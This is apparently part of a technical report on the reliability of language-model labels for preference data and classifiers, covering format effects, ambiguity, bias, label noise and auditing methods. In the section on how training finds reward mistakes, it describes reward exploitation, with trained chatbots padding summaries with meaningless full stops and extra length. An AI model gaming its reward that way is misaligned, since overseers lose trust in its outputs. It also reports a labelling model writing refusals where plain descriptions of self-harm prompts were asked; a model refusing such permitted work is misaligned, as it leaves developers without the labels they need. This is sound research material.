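Much of the 60% disagreement between ratings and direct choices in *Peering Through Preferences* involves ties. Annotators either rated each reply in a pair from 1 to 7 or chose between the two, with "equal" allowed. People gave both kinds of label for 500 pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so for 42,000.

| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same reply | 27.3% | 14.3% |
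| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favoured opposite replies | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Outright reversals therefore happened much less than 60% of the time. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's ties also include the pairs where its choice changed after the swap, so position bias causes part of the disagreement between its results in the two formats.

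Differences between people may explain the human result as much as the format does. When the researchers compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point if only one side said "equal", agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, the table gives 63.1% agreement between people's ratings and choices. Changing the format therefore made about as much difference as changing the annotator, and the examples in the paper suggest that different people often supplied the two labels. In one example, the people making choices preferred a reply for its density, while those giving ratings marked it down for that. But in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, the same students gave both kinds of label and still contradicted themselves, so the format has some effect of its own.

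The researchers then tested whether the answer format affected models trained on the labels. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. A small chatbot, Alpaca, wrote 64 replies to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best. People compared the picked replies with those of an older OpenAI model, once by choosing between them and once by rating them.

When people chose directly between replies, a randomly picked Alpaca reply won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-based reward model's pick won 39.2% and the choice-based reward model's pick won 45.1%. When people rated the replies instead, the ratings-based model improved on the random pick by 5 percentage points and the choice-based model by about 4, so the choice-based model no longer had its lead of almost six points.

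The evidence is too weak to conclude that each format does best on tests in that format. With 553 test prompts, a one-point difference is well within chance, and the six-point lead is not far outside it. The two reward models also differed in more than label format, because the one trained on choices used a different loss and ignored all ties. The result does show that a test in the same format as the training labels can exaggerate their advantage. A developer who trains on pairwise choices should therefore also have people rate the resulting replies one at a time.

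### Items with two acceptable labels

Some items have more than one reasonable label. Without context, the comment "Well done, genius" could be a friendly joke or an insult, so a careful annotator might accept both "toxic" and "not toxic". A yes/no question makes the annotator pick one, and the stored label doesn't show that the other was also acceptable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this forced choice with a "response set", in which annotators mark every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose that 100 people label two comments:

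| | "Well done, genius" | A heated political comment |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only "toxic" reasonable | 0 | 30 |
| Consider only "not toxic" reasonable | 0 | 70 |
| Consider both reasonable | 100 | 0 |
| Choose "toxic" when forced to pick one | 30 | 30 |
| Accept "toxic" in a response set | 100 | 30 |

The two comments get identical forced labels, although people disagree about one and agree that the other is ambiguous. A soft label based on the votes doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 0.30 for both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information is lost even when annotators make no mistakes. If there are more possible sets of reasonable answers than permitted answers, nobody can work out the sets from forced choices alone.

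Forcing a choice on ambiguous items affects how well a labeller appears to match people. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are both acceptable for 40% of items, and that people choose "no" on 80% of those. A labeller that never gives an unacceptable label but chooses "yes" on 80% of the ambiguous items will agree with a person on only 73% of all items. If it leaned towards "no" as people do, it would agree on 87%. Because this difference comes entirely from the ambiguous items, a developer who picks the labeller with the highest agreement may be selecting for a tendency to lean the same way as people on those items.

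Guerdan and colleagues compared five models from 2024 or earlier with people who had labelled online comments for toxicity. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people about which comments to block on 61% of items, and Mistral Small did so on 6%. If 40% would have, Sonnet matched people on 42% of items and Mistral Small on 100%. The jump from 6% to 100% suggests that Mistral Small labelled nearly every comment toxic, and that nearly every comment counted as toxic under the 40% assumption. The choice of labeller can therefore depend heavily on information that forced labels don't record, though the study doesn't show which assumption is right.

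The simplest remedy is to add a third answer with a precise meaning, such as "Maybe: choose this whenever both 'yes' and 'no' are reasonable". In the researchers' simulations, one human label per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a labeller as three forced labels. People do use such options, as the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study did with "neither". Tripathi's results suggest that offering a language model the option may not be enough. Asking it separately whether each answer is reasonable would at least make it consider both.

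### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

When a model answers a yes/no question about a single text, it can favour one of the two answers. Which one it favours depends on the model and the question. GPT-4 leaned towards "yes" on most of Pangakis and colleagues' tasks, while GPT-4o mini leaned heavily towards "no" in Camuffo and colleagues' experiment.

Recent work has measured this bias less often than position bias. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on claims taken from American opinion surveys. The models stated how far they agreed with each claim on scales with two to ten points. On the two-point scale, which allowed only "agree" or "disagree", Gemma leaned towards agreement, and all three models' answers matched those of the surveys' human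 respondents much less well than on scales with four or more points.

The numbers attached to the answers also mattered. In one version 1 meant "agree" and 2 meant "disagree", and in the other the numbers were reversed. This swap changed the distance between Llama's answers and the human ones by 0.137 on a measure from 0 to 1, compared with an average distance of 0.171 over all scales. An apparent tendency to agree can therefore be partly a tendency to choose a particular number. Mistral occasionally answered "3 (There is no difference)", although only 1 and 2 were permitted. Constrained decoding would have turned that reply into "agree" or "disagree".

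The wording of a comparison can have a similar effect. The 2026 survey of reward modelling describes an experiment in which models' answers to mathematical comparisons were biased towards the word used in the question, such as "more" or "less", even when its logical content stayed the same.

A developer can test whether a labeller leans towards "yes" or "no" by asking each question in both directions. A labeller that answers "yes" to both "Is this dose safe?" and "Is this dose unsafe?" has contradicted itself. Averaging the probability of "yes" to the first question with the probability of "no" to the second will cancel some of the bias. The two questions must be exact opposites. The correct answer to both "Is this dose safe?" and "Is this dose too high?" can be "no", because a dose can also be dangerously low. Like reversing the order of two replies, this method cannot catch a consistent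 mistake. A labeller that is too lenient about doses will call an unsafe dose safe whichever way the question is asked.

### Preferences that go in circles

Pairwise choices can contradict one another even when each one looks reasonable. If a labeller prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits its answers. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent such a cycle either. If the three hard labels count equally, the best-fitting scores are identical, so together the labels give the reward model no information about which reply is better.

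Tripathi and colleagues looked for such contradictions in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several replies to each prompt. They used two Llama 3 models from 2024 as labellers and found contradictions in 10.8% of samples with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter model. The rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0% when the models judged only how well the replies followed instructions.

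Most of the contradictions may come from comparisons between closely matched items. A labeller that tossed a coin for each of the three comparisons among A, B and C would produce a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. In the newer tests in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, labellers whose answers changed more often with the order of the items also produced more contradictions among three items, with a correlation of 0.93. The paper concludes that the contradictions are largely another sign of the same indecision.

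Circles can also come from a labeller that never hesitates. Suppose that it picks whichever reply is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Caution | C | A | B |

Suppose a model has to choose between three answers, two at a time, and picks whichever wins on more criteria. Answer A beats B on accuracy and caution, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and caution. These choices form a circle, and repeating the comparisons would give the same result every time. A developer can avoid this by asking about one criterion at a time and deciding in advance how to weight the results.

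Scoring each reply separately also prevents circular preferences, because numbers have an order, but replies of similar quality may tie. Having the labeller rank all the replies at once prevents them too, but the third reply can affect how the other two are ranked. In another test by Tripathi and colleagues, replacing only the third reply reversed the order of the other two in 10.5% of samples for the smaller Llama model and 7.1% for the larger one. When the reply being replaced came first in the prompt, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%.

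### A change of format that reversed a ranking

When a text doesn't contain the answer, a fixed list of options can encourage a model to guess. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested this with 360 questions about gender stereotypes. In one example, a boy and a girl stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at mathematics. Half the questions came with a text that gave the answer, and for the other half the only correct answer was that nobody could tell.

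The same three small models answered each question in several formats. In the fixed format, they chose the male person, the female person or "undetermined". In the open format, they wrote an answer, and a larger Qwen model matched it to one of those options. For the questions without an answer, the bias score is the share of wrong answers multiplied by how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype. It ranges from −100 to 100, and 0 means no overall bias.

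| Model | Bias, fixed options | Bias, open answer | Correctly undetermined, fixed options | Correctly undetermined, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 1.4 | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 7.9 | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | 9.2 | 79.0% | 66.3% |

Mistral was the most biased model with fixed options and the least biased with open answers, while Gemma went from least to most biased. Mistral improved because it guessed less often, although its guesses were no fairer. The table implies that about 72% of its guesses followed the stereotype with fixed options, compared with about 78% of the few it made with open answers. The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because the Qwen model sometimes classified answers that were merely unclear as "undetermined".

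Open answers did not help every model. Gemma guessed more often with open answers, and its accuracy was only 55% when it was instructed not to explain its reasoning. Asking for the reasoning raised accuracy to 78%, about the same as with fixed options.

In a third format, the models rated their agreement with a statement such as "The boy is bad at math". Between 22% and 35% of these ratings strongly supported the stereotype, but ratings in the opposite direction cancelled them out in the average, so the bias scores were close to zero for all three models.

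These were small models, and the experiment measured their bias instead of the quality of training labels. The models could also answer "undetermined", which a forced binary choice would not allow. A labeller that could answer only "the boy" or "the girl" would have had no correct answer to half of the questions. Adding an option such as "the text does not say" makes a correct label possible, but its position affects how often a model chooses it correctly. Mistral chose "undetermined" correctly 83% of the time when it was listed first, and 52% of the time when it was between the female and the male option. Gemma did best when the option came last, so a developer who adds one should also vary its position.

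## What do labelling errors do to the model trained on them?

A model in training fits patterns across thousands of examples, so random labelling errors largely cancel out. If the errors follow a pattern, the model learns that pattern too.

### Random flips

Suppose that reply A deserves to win a share *p* of the comparisons between two kinds of reply, and that a share *e* of the labels then flip at random. A gets the winning label either when it deserved to win and the label survived, or when it deserved to lose and the label flipped:

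observed rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*

If A should win 70% of the time and 25% of labels are flipped at random, A wins 60% of the labels. Its lead over an even split halves, from 20 percentage points to 10. In general, randomly flipping a fraction *e* of the labels multiplies the lead by 1 − 2*e*.

Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many labels. More generally, the number needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the labelling error rate.

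| Labels that flip | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

At a 50% error rate, the labels contain no information. Labels can be this inaccurate without anyone flipping them on purpose. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that small models' labels fell to chance level on subjective preferences.

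Random flips also limit the gap between the scores a reward model gives two replies. When 25% of labels flip, a reply that should always win gets only 75% of the labels. It still scores higher than the other reply, but the best-fitting gap is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Error-free hard labels would set no limit on the gap.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward ranks every pair of replies correctly, the best chatbot that training could produce with it is better on average than the starting model. This holds under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the proof doesn't show how much better the chatbot is. If flipped labels halve every gap between the reward's scores, the effect on training is the same as doubling the penalty, so the chatbot changes less.

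They also propose a different kind of loss for data with random flips. Let *z* be the better reply's lead in score. The loss is ℓ(*z*) when the label is right and ℓ(−*z*) when it has flipped. If the two always add up to a constant *K*, the average loss is

(1 − *e*)ℓ(*z*) + *e*ℓ(−*z*) = (1 − 2*e*)ℓ(*z*) + *eK*

The flips only rescale the average loss and add a constant, so the scores that minimise it are the same as with perfect labels. The cross-entropy loss lacks this property. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes an alternative called cDPO, which turns hard labels into soft ones according to the flip rate, so the developer needs an estimate of that rate.

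### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose that one reply in each pair is padded, and that the shorter reply is better in 70% of the pairs. A labeller that favours length wrongly picks the padded reply in half of those cases and never wrongly picks the shorter one. It mislabels 35% of the pairs, and the shorter reply wins only 35% of them. If the same number of errors were spread at random across the pairs, the shorter reply would still win 56%.

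With enough labels, a reward model trained on the labels with random errors learns to score the shorter reply higher, while one trained on the labels with length errors learns to score the padded reply higher. More labels from the same labeller only increase the second model's confidence in that ranking.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express this by splitting a classifier's expected error into two parts:

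error ≈ (distance from the correct labels to the labeller's) + (distance from the labeller's labels to the classifier's)

These are distances between probabilities, measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger training set makes the classifier imitate the labeller more closely, which reduces the second part but leaves the first unchanged.

Some one-sided errors behave like random ones. If a labeller makes more mistakes when the better reply comes second, a developer can spread the mistakes equally across both positions by swapping the replies, along with their labels, in a random half of the pairs. Nishimori and colleagues prove that for reward models such errors are equivalent to random flips at the average rate. Their example is an annotator who prefers GPT-4's replies to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. But they assume that the error rate doesn't depend on the content of the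 replies. If GPT-4's replies are also longer or more polished, a reward model can still learn to reward those features.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the winner and loser in 30% of the training pairs from four public preference datasets. They trained reward models of several sizes on the altered data and tested them on held-out pairs. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept.

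| Reward model built from | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (350 million parameters) | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama (1 billion) | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat (7 billion) | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that flipped labels don't affect performance until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. Their figures are less reassuring, because guessing is already right half the time. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 90% of that is right on 63% of pairs, which is 13 points above guessing instead of 20. A model that keeps 79% is right on about 55%, or 5 points above guessing.

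However, the datasets already contained some errors before the flips. If 25% of the original labels were wrong at random, flipping 30% of all the labels would leave 40% wrong, and the reward models held up well for that error rate.

As expected from the arithmetic, the models' probabilities moved towards 0.5 as more labels were flipped. Accuracy doesn't reflect this shift because it depends only on which reply scores higher. The flips even improved calibration on UltraFeedback, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

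Label errors can harm later steps of training more than the reward model's accuracy suggests. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested the final models on two tasks. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This also fits the arithmetic, since going from 10% to 20% errors cuts the lead of correct labels over wrong ones by a quarter, while going from 35% to 45% cuts it by two thirds. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, but it made the models worse when the labels were completely random.

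The harm from labelling errors also depends on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred reply in each pair relative to the rejected one. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate of a DPO-trained model by 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot test. With the paper's own variant of DPO, the win rate fell by 2.9%.

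A model's accuracy on test pairs may not reveal the damage from labelling errors. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the win rates of the two models fell as label noise increased. But one model's accuracy on test pairs barely dropped, and the other's rose slightly, possibly because the noise kept it from overfitting to weak preferences.

### Does a small gain in agreement matter?

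The label flips in these experiments were artificial. Lee and colleagues instead tested whether better AI labels lead to a better model. They trained two models to summarise Reddit posts and changed only the labeller's prompt. Labels made with a short instruction agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs of summaries, and labels made with a detailed instruction and chain of thought agreed on 78.0%. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on the second set of labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

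That effect is surprisingly large. If every disagreement with people were a random error, the improvement in the labels would help only as much as adding about 15% more data. The result may therefore reflect something other than the agreement rate. For instance, the detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, which could have changed the kind of mistakes the labeller made as well as their number.

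The test compared only two models, so chance differences between training runs or evaluations could also have contributed to the gap. Against the untrained baseline, the model with the better labels won 67% of comparisons and the other won 63%. But in the study's main experiment, a model trained on labels from the same detailed prompt won 71%, so results for that prompt varied by four points, as much as the gap between the two prompts.

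Other results from the study also suggest that agreement is an unreliable guide to how well the trained model performs. The reward model trained on the worse labels predicted held-out human preferences better, with 77.9% accuracy against 74.2%. When the researchers replaced the large labeller with the extra-small one, agreement fell by about 15 points, to 62.7%, but the chatbot's win rate against the baseline fell by only 3 points, and not at all after correcting for length.

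One explanation is that much of the small labeller's error cancelled out, because averaging over both orders reduced the effect of its position bias. The reward model trained on its labels was right on 66.4% of held-out pairs, slightly more often than the labels were, although the two figures come from different samples. Lee and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone draws a firm conclusion about how much agreement matters.

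### Classifiers trained on a model's labels

Studies seem to disagree about how much worse text classifiers perform when trained on a language model's labels instead of human ones. *Supervised Text Classification with LLM-Generated Training Labels*, an anonymous conference submission, covers 14 tasks from social science articles and reports a median F1 0.039 lower with GPT-4's labels than with human labels. But Lu and Smith found that a classifier of shopping products was 96.26% accurate when trained on human labels and 66.05% accurate when trained on a small model's labels.

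The 14-task study trained three small text classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on about 1,000 labels per task, then tested them on 1,000 texts with human labels. The table shows median scores across the tasks.

| Model and labels | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT, GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT, human labels | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
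| DistilBERT, GPT-4 labels | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, human labels | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, GPT-4 labels | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The small headline gap therefore describes BERT much better than the other two models. It also doesn't show that the kind of mistake changed. GPT-4 gave too many "yes" labels, with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.80, and the classifiers trained on its labels did the same. A BERT model trained on such labels to filter toxic comments would catch more of them but remove many more harmless ones.

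GPT-4's labels were still far more useful than a small set of human labels. The three models had median F1 scores between 0.34 and 0.37 when trained on 250 human labels.

Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa on labels from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They repeated each training run five times and averaged the results.

| Task | Accuracy: human labels | Accuracy: 3B labels | Accuracy: 7B labels | Macro F1: human labels | Macro F1: 3B labels | Macro F1: 7B labels |
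|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Political stance in manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The labeller's size explains much of the collapse on products, since training on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's labels recovered most of the loss. GPT-4 is far larger than both Qwen models. Size isn't the only factor, though, because the larger Qwen model's labels produced a worse classifier of tweets than the smaller model's did.

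The task also matters. Classifying film reviews is a balanced yes/no task, and even the smaller model could label them well enough to train on. Products fall into several categories, so a labeller can misjudge the boundaries between them. If it files most kitchen appliances under "household" instead of "electronics", the classifier learns the wrong boundary, and thousands more labels will reinforce the error.

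Labelling errors harm the trained model's performance most on rare classes. On manifestos and tweets, where some classes are much rarer than others, macro F1 fell further than accuracy. Lu and Smith checked errors by hand and found that both the labeller and the classifier trained on its labels did poorly on the rare classes.

Unlike the other study, the 14-task study had GPT-4 label every text five times and kept only the 85% or so that got the same label each time, which removed many of the likely errors. Its classifiers trained on human labels also scored much lower than the other study's, so there was less room for a fall of 30 points.

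Training on model labels also made individual predictions less stable. On the manifestos, 82% of the classifier's predictions stayed the same across all five training runs with human labels, compared with 50% with labels from the smaller Qwen model and 30% with labels from the larger one. Two developers who trained on the same 7B labels could therefore get classifiers that have similar accuracy but disagree about many texts.

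### When the classifier beats its labellers

A classifier can also be more accurate than the models that labelled its training data, if some of those models' errors are random. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) asked three open models a yes/no question, whether the wording of a news sentence was biased, and used the majority vote as the label. They then trained RoBERTa on about 34,000 of these sentences and, separately, on about 3,000 sentences with expert labels.

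On expert-labelled test sentences, the labellers' majority vote had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.639, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect labels. The classifier trained on those majority labels scored 0.662. The classifier trained on expert labels scored slightly higher, at 0.678, but its training and test sentences came from the same dataset.

| Training labels | Precision | Recall | MCC |
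|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from experts | 0.916 | 0.772 | 0.678 |
| 34,000 from models | 0.875 | 0.814 | 0.662 |
| 3,000 from models | 0.829 | 0.859 | 0.638 |

Training on model labels raised recall and lowered precision, as with GPT-4's labels. The larger set, which had 11 times as many sentences as the experts had labelled, reduced this imbalance but did not remove it.

Horych and colleagues then edited sentences to test what the classifiers had learned. Replacing one minority group with another should not change whether a sentence is biased. The classifier trained on expert labels passed 89.5% of these tests, compared with 85.2% for the one trained on model labels. Inserting loaded words such as "shockingly" should make a neutral sentence biased. The classifier trained on model labels passed 66.4% of these tests, compared with 41.3% for the one trained on expert labels. Training on model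 labels thus made the classifier more sensitive to loaded words, but also to which minority group a sentence mentioned, which it should have ignored.

### Errors on the hardest pairs

A single error rate doesn't show which examples the labeller gets wrong. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 label pairs of summaries for which people had recorded how confident they were in their preference. The labeller was less accurate on pairs where people were less confident.

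If a labeller is wrong on 5% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its overall error rate is 25%. But the easy labels keep 90% of their signal, while the hard ones keep only 10%. A reward model trained on these labels may recognise an obviously bad reply and still be unable to rank two decent ones. As the chatbot improves, it produces fewer obviously bad replies, so the reward model more often has to compare decent ones, which it learned to do less well.

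Leaving out the hard pairs doesn't solve this. Lin and colleagues made easy pairs by prompting a model for one good reply and one bad one, so nobody had to label them. They made hard pairs by sampling two ordinary replies and having Llama 3.3 choose the better one. For medium pairs, they combined an ordinary reply with a deliberately good or bad one. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained chatbot's replies to those of its starting model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

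| Pairs used to train the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs only | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| All kinds, from easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| All kinds, with the stages shuffled | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| All kinds, from hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

The last three rows use the same pairs, so the order accounts for the difference in their results. Lin and colleagues suggest that starting with clear comparisons stabilises training before it reaches the noisier ones. The shuffled mixture did no better than ordinary pairs alone, which suggests that adding cleaner labels was not enough by itself.

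These win rates may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o could share some of Llama 3.3's preferences, such as a liking for longer replies.

### How training finds the reward's mistakes

A labelling error that is rare in the training set can become common in the chatbot's replies, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies contain a phrase that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. This error would be easy to miss in a random sample of replies. But if the chatbot writes 16 replies to a question and training promotes the top scorer, that reply will contain the phrase about 15% of the time, or 63% of the time with 100 replies. Training then makes the phrase more common in the next batch.

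The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this process, but not by much if it is weak. Lee and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.95 and the penalty a weight of 0.05. The chatbot that would score best under this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor proportional to

e^(0.95*r*/0.05) = e^(19*r*)

where *r* is the reply's reward. If the reward model overrates one reply by 0.1, that reply becomes 6.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly scored one. In a comparison between two equally good replies, the same mistake would only move the reward model's prediction from 50% to 52.5%. Real training stops well before it reaches this optimum, but the calculation shows why a bias too small to notice in the labels can still matter.

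Random flips give the chatbot less to exploit than a consistent bias does, because with enough data they lower the reward for good features without adding a reward for bad ones. In a small dataset, some flips will coincide by chance with a particular phrase or style, and the reward model may learn to favour it. More labels make this less likely, but they don't remove a consistent preference for long replies, which the chatbot can still exploit.

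Lee and colleagues saw what looked like this kind of exploitation in their models' summaries. Models trained on either human or AI labels often added meaningless full stops or spaces at the end, which the researchers removed before people judged the summaries. The summaries also grew longer, from an average of 132 characters before reinforcement learning to 164 with AI labels and 161 with human labels. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail, but the increase was nearly the same with both kinds of label.

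## How can a model's labels be checked and corrected?

Before training on a model's labels, developers can look for consistent errors by having people label some of the same items. Published results about a labeller can't replace this check, because they may not hold for a new task. Asirvatham and colleagues, whose work OpenAI supported, compared GPT models with people on more than 1,000 labelling tasks. They concluded that the models were generally indistinguishable from human evaluators and that the exact prompt did not matter. In demonstrations by Camuffo and colleagues, however, changes such as rewording the prompt or switching models shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

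### A random sample and a table of errors

The check starts with a random sample from the collection that the model will label. Qualified people label the sample without seeing the model's answers, which might sway them. The developer should use other items to improve the prompt, because a prompt adjusted to fix mistakes in one sample will perform better on that sample than on the rest of the collection.

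For a yes/no question, the results fit in a two-by-two table. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sampled comments are toxic, and that the labeller catches 80% of them and clears 95% of the harmless ones:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "yes" | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Labelled "no" | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The labeller has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It agrees with people on 93.5% of comments, but 45 of its 125 "yes" labels (36%) are wrong.

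A smaller sample leaves the detection rate very uncertain when true cases are rare. A random sample of 200 comments would contain only about 20 toxic ones, and a labeller that caught 16 of them could have a true detection rate of about 58% to 92%. The developer can find more true cases by sampling extra comments that the labeller flagged, but must then weight the results to match the whole collection, because a sample balanced this way contains too few of the cases the labeller missed.

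### Where the errors fall

Overall figures can hide a group of items on which the labeller fails. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama 3.3 describe 200 prompts in a fixed format, and 96% of its answers were usable. All eight failures were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful requests about self-harm. For those eight, the model wrote refusals or messages of support instead of descriptions. A developer who dropped the failures would lose over a third of a category that is important in a safety dataset.

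The remedy is to make a separate table of errors for each group that matters, such as each language, topic or type of author. For pairwise choices, the groups should include pairs in which the better reply came first and pairs in which it was shorter. A small group may need to be sampled separately to get enough examples. Separate tables are essential if the labels will be used to compare groups, as in the comparison of hostile posts from two political parties.

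### May the model replace human labellers?

Error rates alone don't settle whether a labeller is good enough, since the people it would replace also make mistakes. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual people. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test then works like this:

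1. Set aside one person's labels. For each item, compare how well that person and the model match the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the higher cost of human labels.
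4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model matches the other annotators better than one annotator does on 18, that annotator matches them better on 12, and the two tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well on a share of 0.88 of the items and the annotator on 0.82. Without an allowance in the model's favour, this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14). With an allowance of 0.1, the model clearly wins (*p* = 0.002). The result therefore depends partly on how much the developer values the savings from using a model, and a model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

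Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and method passed. With so many combinations, some may have passed by luck.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when hundreds of crowd workers each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items. A program repeatedly draws a random set of items, picks several human labels for each, replaces one of them with the model's label, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the model passes if the evidence shows that the swap raises disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, by less than 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, it must stay above 0.56 after the swap.

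Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard chain-of-thought prompt, the models passed the test in 35% of model-dataset combinations (71 of 201). Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47%, although trying more prompts also makes a pass by chance more likely. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers advise against using it when alpha among human labellers is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared judgment for the model to preserve.

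Both tests compare the model with what people have in common, so a mistake that the model shares with most people helps it pass. Camuffo and colleagues would also avoid model labels, or treat them only as advice to a person who decides, in cases such as hiring, clinical diagnosis, and concepts on which experts disagree.

### Correcting the rate but not the labels

The table of errors also lets a developer estimate how common toxic comments are in a collection that nobody has checked. If θ is the true share of toxic comments, the labeller flags

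share flagged = detection rate × θ + false-alarm rate × (1 − θ)

If it flags 12.5% of the comments, solving for θ gives

θ = (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10

This is the same correction that gave equal rates of hostility for the two political parties. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

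The correction lowers the estimated rate from 12.5% to 10%, but it doesn't fix any labels. In a collection of a million comments, 45,000 of the 125,000 "yes" labels would still be wrong, and the calculation doesn't show which ones. A classifier trained on the labels would learn from those errors too. The share of "yes" labels that are wrong also depends on the true rate. If only 2% of comments were toxic, 75% of the same labeller's "yes" labels would be wrong.

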